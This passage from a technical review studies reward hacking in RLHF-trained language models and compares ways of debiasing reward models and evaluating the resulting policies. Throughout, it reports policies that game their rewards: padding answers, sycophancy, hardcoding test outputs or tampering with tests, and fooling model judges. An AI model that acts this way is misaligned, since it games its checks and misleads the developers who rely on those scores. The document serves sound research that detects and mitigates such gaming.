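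The method also takes 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

A less resource-intensive option is to edit existing responses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) makes changes that should never improve a response, such as adding typos, swapping words or inserting an unrelated sentence. Training penalises the reward model whenever the edited version scores higher than the original. The paper reports that reward models trained with a combination of such methods reduced reward hacking and produced better policies. An unrelated sentence is a crude form of padding, but the edits don't cover the fluent, relevant padding that policies usually produce.

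### Correcting the reward model or auditing the policy

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods under PPO. Its own method, ARA, trains two models against a fixed reward model. A "hacker" learns to get high scores, while an "auditor" learns to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The hacker also gets more reward for responses the auditor accepts, so both have to improve.

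To train the auditor, ARA labels a hacker's response as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred response but its activations in the reward model differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. The normal direction runs from the rejected response to the preferred one. The final policy is trained on the reward r × Aᵞ, where r is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate that the response is genuine, and γ sets the severity of the penalty. This works as a penalty only when r is positive, because shrinking a negative score toward zero raises it.

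The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hardcoding test outputs or tampering with tests. "Retrained reward model" means one retrained on the hacker's responses, without the auditor.

| Reward | Average length (tokens) | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 142 | 34.1% | 3.8% |
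| Ordinary reward model | 341 | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 219 | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 206 | 43.7% | 36.1% |
| Adv-RM | 198 | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| ODIN | 192 | 48.4% | 38.2% |
| Retrained reward model | 184 | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| ARA | 157 | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The ensemble removed 61% of the length that ordinary PPO had added, Adv-RM removed 72% and the retrained reward model removed 79%. Retraining on exploits produced slightly shorter outputs than ODIN, although ODIN is designed to target length. ARA did best on all three measures, and GPT-4o also preferred ARA's outputs in the length experiment. ARA isn't fully label-free, though, because Beigi and colleagues check the auditor's examples of genuine responses against measures chosen for each task.

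These figures are encouraging for retraining, but they cover only three behaviours, which the researchers chose in advance. A policy that stopped padding but developed another behaviour outside those three would still look like a success.

### What a policy finds in 200 steps

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead looked for whatever habits the policy developed. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. In one experiment, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a proprietary reward model based on psychologists' judgements scored the reply. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and a public reward model trained on human preferences scored them.

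Separate benchmarks measured quality. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising in both experiments while quality rose and then fell. By the end, the MindEval score had fallen from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the story score from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

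About half of the drop in the MindEval score came from one criterion, which covers natural language and avoiding repeated phrases. The decline wasn't limited to style, since scores on the other four criteria also fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

Opening replies with "Okay" is a problem only when it happens across many replies, which a reward model that scores them one at a time cannot detect. Baldo and colleagues therefore trained on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies and the reward model received the earlier ones as input. Quality still peaked and then declined as the reward rose.

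### Penalties that follow the policy

Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new penalty, which must apply to responses from at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current list, and the training reward becomes

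r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

For example, a reply that scores 1.2 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once might trigger two penalties, which lower its reward to 0.2, below a plainer reply that scores 0.5. A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled response triggers it.

| Training reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
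|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize did better than ordinary training both at their best checkpoints and at the end. But stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have closed about three quarters of the final gap in each experiment. Dynalize's scores also fell from their peak, though some decline is likely whenever the best checkpoint is picked afterwards.

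At the end of ordinary training, counselling replies triggered more than four of the 20 penalties on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. This difference is unsurprising because Dynalize trained the policy to avoid those penalties. MindEval is better evidence, although GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark conversations. When Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 in the original ratings. GLM 5.2's preferences alone therefore don't explain the lead, though a preference shared by all three judges still could.

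Checking every response adds computation to training, and the list tends to grow because the most common habits never fully disappear. Dynalize also can't act on an exploit until it becomes visible. For example, replies opening with "Okay" became more common, as they did in ordinary training, until a penalty explicitly covered them.

The penalties could also lower the scores of good answers. Several of the counselling penalties concern restating what the patient has said, which counsellors often do deliberately, and a language model has to classify how much restating is excessive.

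### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues used Dynalize's list of exploits to test a more permanent repair. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from counselling replies written during training. Each pair contained two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

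The new reward model's held-out accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize with the new reward model produced 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first 20.

The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both under the same title, and at least five other penalties on the new list describe familiar behaviour, such as restating the patient's words before a question or explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. The repair therefore seems to have failed both because some old exploits survived and because new ones appeared. How much each contributed is unclear, because Baldo and colleagues don't report how common the original 20 behaviours were in the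 policy trained against the new reward model alone.

The first list of exploits has many replies that are too long or elaborate, while some of the new exploits are one-word sign-offs such as "Night." The retraining data may have encouraged this, because in every new pair the rejected reply had a listed flaw and the preferred one had none. The reward model could therefore learn to always favour replies that do less. Tie training avoids this by training the model to ignore a feature instead of penalising it. The result also fits the idea that weakening one shortcut can shift a policy towards another.

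Training on the new pairs may also have strengthened shortcuts that GLM 5.2 had not yet identified. The preferred replies had to score highly under the original reward model, so they probably contained plenty of those shortcuts.

The experiment is better evidence against this particular repair than against retraining in general, because it covers one domain, one round of retraining and a reward model that outsiders cannot examine. A language model had noticed and named the exploits, so they may not include subtler problems. Still, it is one of the few experiments to repair a reward model and then look for new exploits in the resulting policy, instead of only checking whether the old ones had gone.

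Repeated retraining has worked better in simulation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which the latest policy generated new responses, a gold reward model labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labelled data. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had drifted far from its starting point. By the fourth, quality no longer collapsed at similar distances. Keeping the data from every round and restarting the policy each time worked best, since policies that had already overoptimised were hard to correct.

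Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The models were very small by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models. The comparisons covered whatever the policy wrote, so they required no list of exploits. However, the labels came from the same gold model that judged quality. Real annotators might share some of the reward model's weaknesses, and their fresh labels would then preserve those weaknesses.

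*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the list-based approach without first needing a policy to find the exploits. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. Each explanation is tested by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one, then checking whether the scores change as predicted. The best versions of the explainer pass both tests 38% to 48% of the time.

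The method used 50 pairs of responses to identify six likely biases in one reward model, including padding, polished language and overly assertive wording. He and colleagues then rewrote rejected responses to include these features and fine-tuned three reward models on the new pairs. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced at least 60% of each gain, so the targeted pairs added between 0.4 and 3.1 points more than ordinary data did.

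As in the Dynalize experiment, the biases appear by design in the rejected responses, so the reward model could learn to penalize careful wording or useful detail. He et al. tested the reward models but did not train a policy against them.

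## Why higher held-out accuracy may not give a better policy

Many of the studies described so far report that debiasing raised a reward model's held-out accuracy, and several report nothing beyond that. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it counts every mistake equally, ignores the size of the gap between two scores, and depends on which responses are in the test. The kind of mistake, the size of the gap and the responses being scored all affect what a policy learns. Repairing a reward model can also leave its accuracy nearly unchanged. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on known exploits, its accuracy was almost identical to the original's.

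### Optimisation seeks out the worst errors

Suppose 1 in 100 of a policy's responses is bad, and the reward model scores the bad ones above all others but otherwise ranks responses correctly. A random pair contains exactly one bad response about 2% of the time, and these are the only pairs the reward model gets wrong, so its accuracy is about 98%.

Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With the same reward model, and therefore the same held-out accuracy, this probability is 7.7% for n = 8, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256.

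A much less accurate reward model can select better responses. In this example, the quality of good responses follows a standard normal distribution, and bad responses are five standard deviations below the good average. A second reward model scores each response as its quality plus random noise with the same standard deviation as the good responses' quality, which makes it about 75% accurate. With n = 8, the 98% model selects responses that are on average 0.9 standard deviations above the good average, compared with 1.0 above for the 75% model. With n = 64, the 98% model's selections are 1.1 below the good average, and the 75% model's are 1.7 above it. The 75% model misranks many more pairs, but mostly pairs of similar quality.

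The 98% model's flaw would be easy to overlook in a held-out test because it barely lowers measured accuracy. If annotators choose the better response 80% of the time, a perfect reward model agrees with 80% of their labels and the flawed one with 78.8%.

The KL-regularised optimal policy is also vulnerable to reward errors. If the reference policy produces bad responses 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them half a point above all other responses, which score the same, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces bad responses 60% of the time.

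Real training may take a long time to exploit reward model errors on rare responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves that under policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, errors on sufficiently improbable responses have almost no effect on the policy, because each response influences the update in proportion to its probability. But the proof covers a fixed amount of training, and the maximum probability a response can have for the proof to apply shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. One response in 100 is also not very improbable. At 512 responses per step, the number in Baldo and colleagues' runs, a policy would write about five bad responses at every step, and training would reinforce them.

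The danger from a flaw therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against language models that judged whether answers were correct. The first flaw a policy exploited was generally the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of which flaw the policy would exploit first.

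Some reward model errors help the policy learn. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Training on the true reward first shifts the policy towards the mediocre response, because it is common and better than average. Progress then stalls, since nearly everything the policy writes earns the same reward. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its accuracy is lower, but training is faster because the policy moves straight to the best response. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, so it shows that helpful errors can exist but not how common they are.

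### Score differences matter as well as rankings

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. The key quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses:

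Var = ½ × average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

When all the responses score nearly the same, policy gradient methods have little to reinforce or discourage, so the gradient is close to zero. This alone doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after the first few steps. Razin and colleagues rule that out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

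Var^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

A reward model can use a wide range of scores overall and still give one policy's responses nearly equal scores. Suppose its scores run from 0 to 1, with gibberish near 0, and a policy is equally likely to write any of four sensible responses, which score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 from worst to best. The ranking is perfect, but at β = 0.1 the optimal KL-regularised policy produces the best response only 29% of the time, compared with 25% before training. A second reward model scores the same four responses, in the same order, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1. It ranks half the pairs incorrectly, yet its optimal policy produces the best response more than 99.9% of the time.

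The first reward model might suit a weaker policy that often writes gibberish, because it separates gibberish from sense very clearly. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the starting policy can affect which of two reward models trains it faster, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, using a separate reward model as the true reward. They compared five learned reward models, which differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself, with the true reward and a version of it whose scores were compressed without changing any rankings. The table shows the two extremes of the learned models and the two perfectly accurate rewards, all normalised to a common scale.

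| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised true quality more than training on the true reward did. That lead was temporary, because true quality levelled off sooner with learned reward models and could then fall.

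After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but train the policy slowly, and measuring after one epoch favours whichever reward trains the policy fastest. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

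High variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score. But because that model was inaccurate, the policies' true quality did not rise to match.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* is sometimes taken as evidence for a stronger claim, that reward models can be too accurate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the team behind ODIN) trained reward models to judge the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of answers, saved versions at different stages of training, and used these versions to train T5 language models with PPO. For all three qualities, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

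Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. The most successful reward models gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness, which could explain part of the result, but their scores for factual accuracy varied less.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The largest policy had fewer than a billion parameters, and all the experiments used one question-answering dataset and one reward-model architecture. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones being tested. If the judges made systematic mistakes, a policy could look worse because its reward model didn't share them. And when researchers compare many reward models using a noisy measure, the one that scores best will often not be the most accurate, even if accuracy helps.

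### Weaker optimisation can look like debiasing

Razin and colleagues' result makes it harder to test whether debiasing a reward model has worked. If debiasing shrinks the differences between scores, the policy changes less during training and so pads its responses less, even if the reward model still favours padding just as strongly relative to everything else.

The table illustrates this with the KL-regularised optimum for the earlier example, in which reward = quality + 0.5 × length. Changes in length and quality are in standard deviations, and the last column is the KL divergence from the reference model.

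| Reward | β | Rise in length | Rise in quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality + 0.5 × length | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The same reward, halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same reward, halved | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| quality + 0.25 × length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Halving every score and halving only the weight on length both cut the added length by half, so measuring only length at β = 0.5 would not distinguish them. But only halving the weight on length debiases the reward model. Halving every score also halves the gain in quality, and lowering β then brings back all the added length.

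Researchers can separate the two by putting the rewards on the same scale or by comparing policies at the same KL divergence. Plotting length and quality against KL throughout training is better still, because at a single checkpoint one policy may be at an earlier stage of development than the other. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality with less KL divergence. Comparing policies after the same number of steps can hide this advantage.

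Several label-free methods could shrink score differences. Training on ties pushes two scores together, and an information bottleneck penalises the signals that separate them. The InfoRM experiments compared PPO policies after equal numbers of training steps, so InfoRM's policy may have changed less during training. But it clearly beat a policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a tuned KL penalty. A smaller change in the policy therefore seems unlikely to explain all of InfoRM's advantage in quality, though it could still explain some of the reduction in length.

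Score scale is less of a concern for the RRM results, because multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which response best-of-n selects or which responses Liu and colleagues used as the best and worst for DPO. RRM's shorter outputs in those tests must therefore come from different rankings.

Baldo and colleagues note that the original version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, while their version does not. Dividing cancels a uniform shrinking of the scores, but it also magnifies small differences, including meaningless ones, when a group's scores are nearly equal.

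A debiased reward model may also wrongly appear to have failed if its scores are more widely spread, because the wider spread moves the policy further from its starting point. This may be one reason random pairing lengthened outputs on the RLCD data even though it weakened the correlation between reward and length.

### Test responses differ from the policy's

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but an optimised policy writes responses that differ from both. Lamparth and colleagues' warning about audit data therefore also applies to held-out accuracy.

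Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made an early attempt to measure how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. For each pairing, they optimised a policy against the imperfect model and divided its gain in true reward by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

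The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though these figures are moderate. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still differ greatly. Overoptimisation also depended on the choice of true reward. With one choice, quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, while with another it fell for nearly every reward model.

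The choice of test pairs changed these correlations:

- **Quality of the responses.** For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards highly rated responses.
- **Prompts.** Rewriting more of the test prompts, so that they differed from those used for optimisation, steadily weakened the correlation for PPO.
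- **Subject.** Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result on mathematics, but only 0.15 with the PPO result.

Taking the test responses from the same model as the policy didn't consistently help. It raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. By contrast, Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own.

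The two teams' results may differ because they made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which degrades a reward model's judgement of every kind of response, so almost any test will reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues varied whose responses the reward models learned from, which made each model weak on different kinds of responses. Shortcuts probably cause errors more like those in Razin and colleagues' models, because they do most harm on the responses where a policy has learned to use them. Wen and colleagues' correlations may therefore overstate how well a debiased reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it.

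### Good benchmark scores and ordinary policies

Larger tests with real benchmarks show a similar difference between best-of-n and PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections on seven other tests was 0.87.

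The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models and averaged the results across nine tests. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but above a certain level, higher scores made little difference to the policy. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they matched the policy in two ways.

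First, the reward model and the policy had to start from closely related models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they had some of the highest benchmark scores. This happened even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap between the starting models, and Malik and colleagues don't establish what causes it. Second, results dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO.

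Downloading the highest-scoring reward model and using it with an unrelated policy is therefore risky. Malik and colleagues recommend copying that model's training method instead. In debiasing experiments, too, a disappointing policy may reflect a mismatch with the reward model rather than a failure to remove shortcuts.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models of two sizes. They trained two only on UltraFeedback and two on a mixture that also included five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train Tulu 2 13B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The best-of-16 and PPO columns are not directly comparable because the first averages only the tests that require longer answers, while the second averages the full set.

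| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. Best-of-n ranked the reward model behind the best policy first, but ranked the one behind the second-best policy last. All four policies scored well above the starting model's 56.8 and within 1.2 points of each other, so their exact order may be partly noise.

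A lead of almost 19 points on RewardBench brought no visible benefit. The two reward models trained only on UltraFeedback gave the best policies, which fits Malik and colleagues' later finding about matching prompts.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after RLHF. Developers may have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some support for this, since scores on RewardBench and their newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

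None of these averages measures shortcut exploitation directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) comes closer by comparing reward models of different sizes. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain reward by producing longer outputs, whereas output length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model also led to better Arena-Hard results when adjusted for style. RewardBench scores were broadly related to reward-model quality, but a higher score did not reliably mean a better policy, and the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

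### When accuracy helps and how to test it better

Accuracy is most useful for best-of-n. A reward model that ranks all the candidates correctly always selects the best one, however close their scores are. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.87 show that accuracy is informative even when it is imperfect. The rare-error example concerns large n, where selection is much stronger than in Malik and colleagues' experiment, which used only 16 samples.

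A reward model with low held-out accuracy will probably train a poor policy, but when reward models are already good, a gain of two or three points from debiasing is not enough to predict a better policy.

The test is more informative when its prompts match those used to train the policy and when it includes more responses to each prompt. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO result from 0.64 to 0.67. For a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. This benefit largely disappeared for PPO when the researchers instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators had to make, because ranking five responses takes more work.

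Another option is Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy, which excuses a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's current average, since training would normally make that response less likely anyway. For example, if the policy's average score is 2, the metric excuses scoring a bad response 1 and a better one 0.5, but it counts the mistake if the scores are 3 and 2.5.

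They tested this with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions. This suggests that mistakes on improbable responses were not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain poorly, at least in these experiments.

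The most promising results come from checking why a reward model prefers a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. This choice counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained on such reasoning could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

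Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method. The models' accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose steadily both times, but quality improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

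Across all the reward models tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a small set of reward models, so the one collapsed policy could account for much of the difference. A single language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each explanation matched them.

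Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce policies that perform differently. Lai and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other only when its verdict was correct and its reasons were sound. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks. Across eight tests, the policy trained with the second reward model averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the first.

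Most of the debiased reward models described so far output only a number, so they give no written reasons to check. The closest substitute is a test like the hard split of RM-Bench, but whoever builds it has to know which shortcut to include.

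## What to measure on the trained policy

Most tests of debiased reward models include only one or two measurements of the resulting policy, usually its win rate and sometimes its average length. These measurements don't show whether the policy stopped exploiting shortcuts, switched to different ones or lost useful content. To find out, researchers need to measure quality and several style features on the policy's own outputs, at a known strength of optimisation.

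### Why shorter output is not enough

A policy may write less simply because the correction shrank the differences between scores and so weakened optimisation.

The correction may also have removed useful content. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced their preference data by length before training the reward model. The policy's answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning and 125 after PPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 25% of comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method lets the weight on length depend on the prompt. The policy trained this way averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy. It won 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. The smaller reduction in length produced the better policy, probably because some prompts need long answers.

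When quality falls, applying only part of the correction can help explain why. If some intermediate strength gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something people value.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

Win rates are hard to interpret because model judges tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

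P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψγ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

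Suppose a model is as good as the baseline (θ = 0) and instruction difficulty has no effect. If φ = 1 and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the raw win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%, while the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark and a large public leaderboard based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

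Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length they asked for. The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so the estimate may be wrong for a policy that nearly always writes more than the baseline. It could also be wrong for a debiased policy that nearly always writes less.

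The bigger danger in debiasing is that the adjustment treats useful detail as padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) compared win rates from people and a model judge for GPT-4 answers written in three ways.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human judges | Model judge, raw | Model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
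| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw figures are much closer to the human ones than the length-adjusted figures are. Some gap between the adjusted and human figures is expected, since people may favour length too, and the adjusted figure estimates a comparison at equal length that nobody made. But people rarely preferred the concise answers, and the adjustment more than doubled those answers' win rate. It could similarly inflate the win rate of a debiased policy that leaves things out.

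Reporting both win rates reduces this risk, and RRM's policies did better on both. Another option is to compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. When Hu and colleagues did this, the model judge's results were within about a point of the human judges' results in all three cases.

### Judges that share the reward model's tastes

A length-controlled win rate corrects only for length. If the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to responses with bullet points or a confident tone, a policy that exploits this will appear to have improved.

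Changing a judge's instructions can reverse its preference between the trained policy and the starting model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, with a reward based on a written list of criteria. A panel of strong language models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the same criteria, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without them. The policy had learned to satisfy the list at the expense of qualities the list left out.

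Choosing a judge from a different developer offers limited protection, because errors optimised to fool one judge also fooled judges from other model families (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. Those policies also fooled the separate "gold" judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that combining judges into a jury doesn't remove the doubts they share.

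Tracking two judges' scores during training gives more information than a single final score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is a sign of reward hacking, and a constant bias in either judge can't cause it. But the effect of length bias on the score grows as the policy pads its responses more. If both judges have this bias, both scores will rise and the gap may stay small.

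### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of correcting a reward model for one shortcut by comparing policies optimised against the original and corrected rewards at the same β. The classification depends on the average change in true quality and in every other shortcut.

| Outcome | True quality | Other shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
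| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

For example, they count a length penalty that made a policy's answers shorter but more overconfident and less accurate as bias substitution.

The table doesn't include the corrected shortcut. If a correction halved the padding and left quality and everything else unchanged, most users would welcome it, but these definitions would count it as having no effect. Researchers should therefore report the corrected shortcut as well.

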